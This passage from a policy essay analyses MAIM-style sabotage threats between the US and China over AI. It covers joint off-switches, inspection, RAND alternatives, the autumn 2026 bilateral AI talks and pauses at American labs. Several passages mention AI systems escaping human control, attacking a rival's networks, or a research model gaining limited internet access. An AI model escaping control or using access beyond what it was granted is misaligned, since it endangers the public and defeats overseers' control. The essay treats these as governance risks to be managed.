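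| **Build joint off-switches** | Let states stop a project together | Yes, if the switch works on its own project |

The first three could still prevent a war. A target that knows the escalation ladder is less likely to mistake a small warning for the start of a large attack, and a strike on a remote site would probably kill fewer people and so cause less anger. But a dominance-seeker could accept all three without changing its plan. It might even welcome an agreed ladder, because a rival that signed one would be accepting some sabotage as legitimate.

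A state that meant to finish its project against opposition could give up a lot by promising not to fortify it. At present it would give up little, because fortification is so difficult anyway. The promise would mean more if burying a data center became practical.

Inspection is more promising, but only if it goes both ways. MAIM's proponents write that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand transparency from its rivals. A state seeking dominance would use that leverage too, because inspectors would tell it how far a rival had got and where it was vulnerable. If the threatening state opened its own laboratories on the same terms, it would risk exposing any secret bid for dominance.

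Vaynman and Volpe's objection, that checking on a rival's AI would expose too many secrets, applies here too. MAIM's proponents suggest that an AI system could examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model. This idea, which they call speculative, would also require each government to believe that the inspecting software wasn't spying. A country that had just received a sabotage threat would be reluctant to install that software next to its most valuable project.

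A joint off-switch would be the most convincing measure, since a state can't dominate others with a project that they can turn off. But a state that wants only security might also refuse it, fearing that its rival would use the switch during a crisis. Requiring both governments' consent to use the switch would remove that fear, but then either government could protect its own project by withholding consent.

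### Tying the threat to a shared danger

The threatener could also narrow the conditions under which it would attack. If it threatens any rival that gets far ahead, the target will assume it wants to protect its own position. A threat against only fully autonomous AI research without agreed safeguards could look more defensive, because an AI that escaped human control would endanger both countries.

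A country seeking dominance could use loss of control as a pretext for a rule that bound only its rival. It would have much more reason to refuse a rule that bound both countries, because autonomous research may be the fastest route to a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib's proposal to throttle China until both countries slow down would therefore look more defensive than a one-sided threat.

A government that fears an accident and threatens only uncontrolled research gives up the right to stop a rival that gains a monopoly by safer methods. This sacrifice would make its fear more believable, but few governments that also fear being dominated would accept it without some other protection.

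The trigger would also need a definition that outsiders could apply, and METR's difficulties at Anthropic suggest that one would be hard to write. Without one, a threatener could call almost any advanced project uncontrolled, and the target would again have to guess.

### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Three proposals by RAND researchers rely less on threats against a rival's AI. One is Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium. In a reversal of MAIM, it calls for the United States and China to formally commit not to preempt each other's progress in AI. It also calls for better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and broad resilience against attacks and accidents involving AI.

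He objects to MAIM partly because he doubts it could work. He and his RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He expects the more pressing dangers to be separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a model causing harm on its own. Destroying Chinese data centers would do little to prevent most of these.

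The pledge not to preempt does poorly on Kydd's test. A state that is ahead loses little by promising not to attack its rival, and a matching promise from the rival protects its lead. Chinese officials might conclude that the United States was giving up an option it didn't need in exchange for China giving up one it might need. Burdette and Demelash found that a leader might attack to preserve a monopoly, so the pledge would still have some value. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, and he treats the pledge as a base for other measures.

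As another part of his first element, Mazarr suggests that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others don't expect it to use them to subjugate anyone. This is a better signal of defensive intent, because a dominance-seeker would have to give up what it wants the capabilities for. But the target can observe such restraint only after the threatener has the capabilities. If AI advances in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, there will be repeated chances to show restraint. If one country suddenly gains an overwhelming lead, its rivals will learn its intentions too late to do anything about them.

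Frelinger and Mueller say their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or restrict its pace. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military uses of AI.

A dominance-seeker would also want both of these things, so a rival couldn't infer much from them. But Rideout does not require the rival to stop anything, which leaves the rival less to fear. A government that adopts it should also have less reason to threaten anyone, because it expects to survive coming second. This depends on second place being survivable, and Fearon and MAIM's proponents disagree about whether it is.

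Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues starts from the position of a state that wants to avert attacks on its own AGI program. He gives it three kinds of tools:

- **Protection** makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by hardening or concealing facilities.
- **Retaliation** makes an attack too costly, although threats to retaliate are less credible against small attacks or ones that nobody can trace.
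- **Reassurance** makes peace more attractive than attacking, through measures such as transparency or sharing technology.

Of the three tools, only sharing technology could reveal much about motives. An actor seeking dominance would also protect its project and threaten to retaliate, since both help it finish, but it would be much less willing to share the technology that gave it a lead. Resilient Equilibrium combines all three tools, while Rideout relies mainly on protection.

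Sharing AI would also be hard for a security-seeker, since it could strengthen a greedy rival. A threatener could share the benefits more safely than the models, perhaps by guaranteeing access to new medicines, but a dominance-seeker could make the same guarantee and still pursue dominance.

### Could reassurance embolden a greedy rival?

The deterrence model predicts that a greedy rival will see attempts to reassure it as weakness. The Chinese responses in a survey experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek give this prediction some support. MAIM's proponents also argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a voluntary halt, such as hacking, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and both would carry on.

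One reply is to take small steps and wait for the rival to match them. This limits how much a greedy rival can gain, but also how much anyone can learn. In the invented example, a dominance-seeker values trust at 30 and winning at 100, so it will refuse a limit only if the limit cuts its chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points. A smaller step is safe for the threatener, but the target learns nothing from it. Several small steps could together be convincing if the threatener can't easily reverse them.

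The threatener can also limit its own AI project while keeping its means of sabotage. A greedy rival that exploited the limit would still face an attack, and a frightened rival would have better evidence that it could comply safely. This is close to the mix of firmness and reassurance that Jervis recommended, but malicious code already planted in the target's data center would undermine this approach.

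The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which MAIM's proponents cite, is a mixed precedent for enforcement. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States protested for years without bombing the radar or threatening to. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation, and it later dismantled the site. The Soviet Union had cheated, as the objection predicts, but the treaty survived.

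An AI agreement might not survive six years of cheating, because an undetected training run could change the balance of power within months, much faster than a radar under construction. Verification would therefore have to be much quicker, and until it is, critics of unenforced promises have the stronger case. Their argument supports punishing violations, but the punishment could be a loss of chips or market access instead of sabotage.

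### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In autumn 2026, the United States and China began to discuss some of the milder remedies. They held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

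The incident channel could help with one kind of misunderstanding. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese networks, an early warning from Washington might keep Beijing from treating the escape as an act of war. The warning would be fairly believable, because governments don't like admitting that they have lost control of something, but a message denying sabotage would be much less believable. A state seeking dominance has no reason to refuse a hotline, so its rivals can't infer its motives from the fact that it has one.

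A hotline also needs somebody to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* noted that public statements left out who would staff the AI channel and what would happen after an alert.

The Chinese side seems to want those details. For *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, spoke to a person involved in the negotiations. The piece listed possible topics for November, starting with what counts as a major risk and which model behaviors amount to a serious loss of control. The list also included rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would follow if a country failed to report one. A narrow sabotage trigger would need an agreed definition of serious loss of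 control, although nobody proposed the definition for that purpose.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described similar aims before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It adds that President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

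At Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had already proposed in October that they discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). These positions don't show that China is the more peaceful of the two. If China is behind, it would give up less under common rules, so a greedy China might propose them as readily as a frightened one. Trump's refusal is also ambiguous, because a country that is ahead may hold on to its advantage out of either greed or fear.

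Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The agreement might reduce the danger of a flash war if both militaries follow it. It would do little to prevent a planned attack, since a human can order sabotage. Neither country has described a way to check the other's compliance.

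On November 24, a caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in the Chinese magazine Caixin still gave November as the date of the next dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced results from it by early December. Abiri suggested discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Common requirements would come closer than a hotline to passing Kydd's test, because they would restrict both countries' companies.

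### The pauses at American laboratories

American companies slowed some of their own work that autumn. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

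No Chinese official appears to have publicly described either measure as American restraint. Global Times had already dismissed Amodei's September essay as containment. In October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier, but it said both governments were willing and did not mention the companies' pauses. Chinese officials may have been reassured in private, and by early December they had had only a few days to respond to Anthropic's announcement.

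They would have had good reasons for doubt. OpenAI stopped to fix a containment failure, which a company bent on winning would also want to fix. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. These pauses are like the brief delay in the invented example, which both kinds of state would accept.

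The pauses also came from companies, while the government said something different. On November 20, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official judging American intentions would probably give more weight to the Treasury secretary than to a company's training schedule. China would have found it harder to dismiss restraint that its inspectors could check and that the companies could not end whenever they chose, but only Washington could have offered that.
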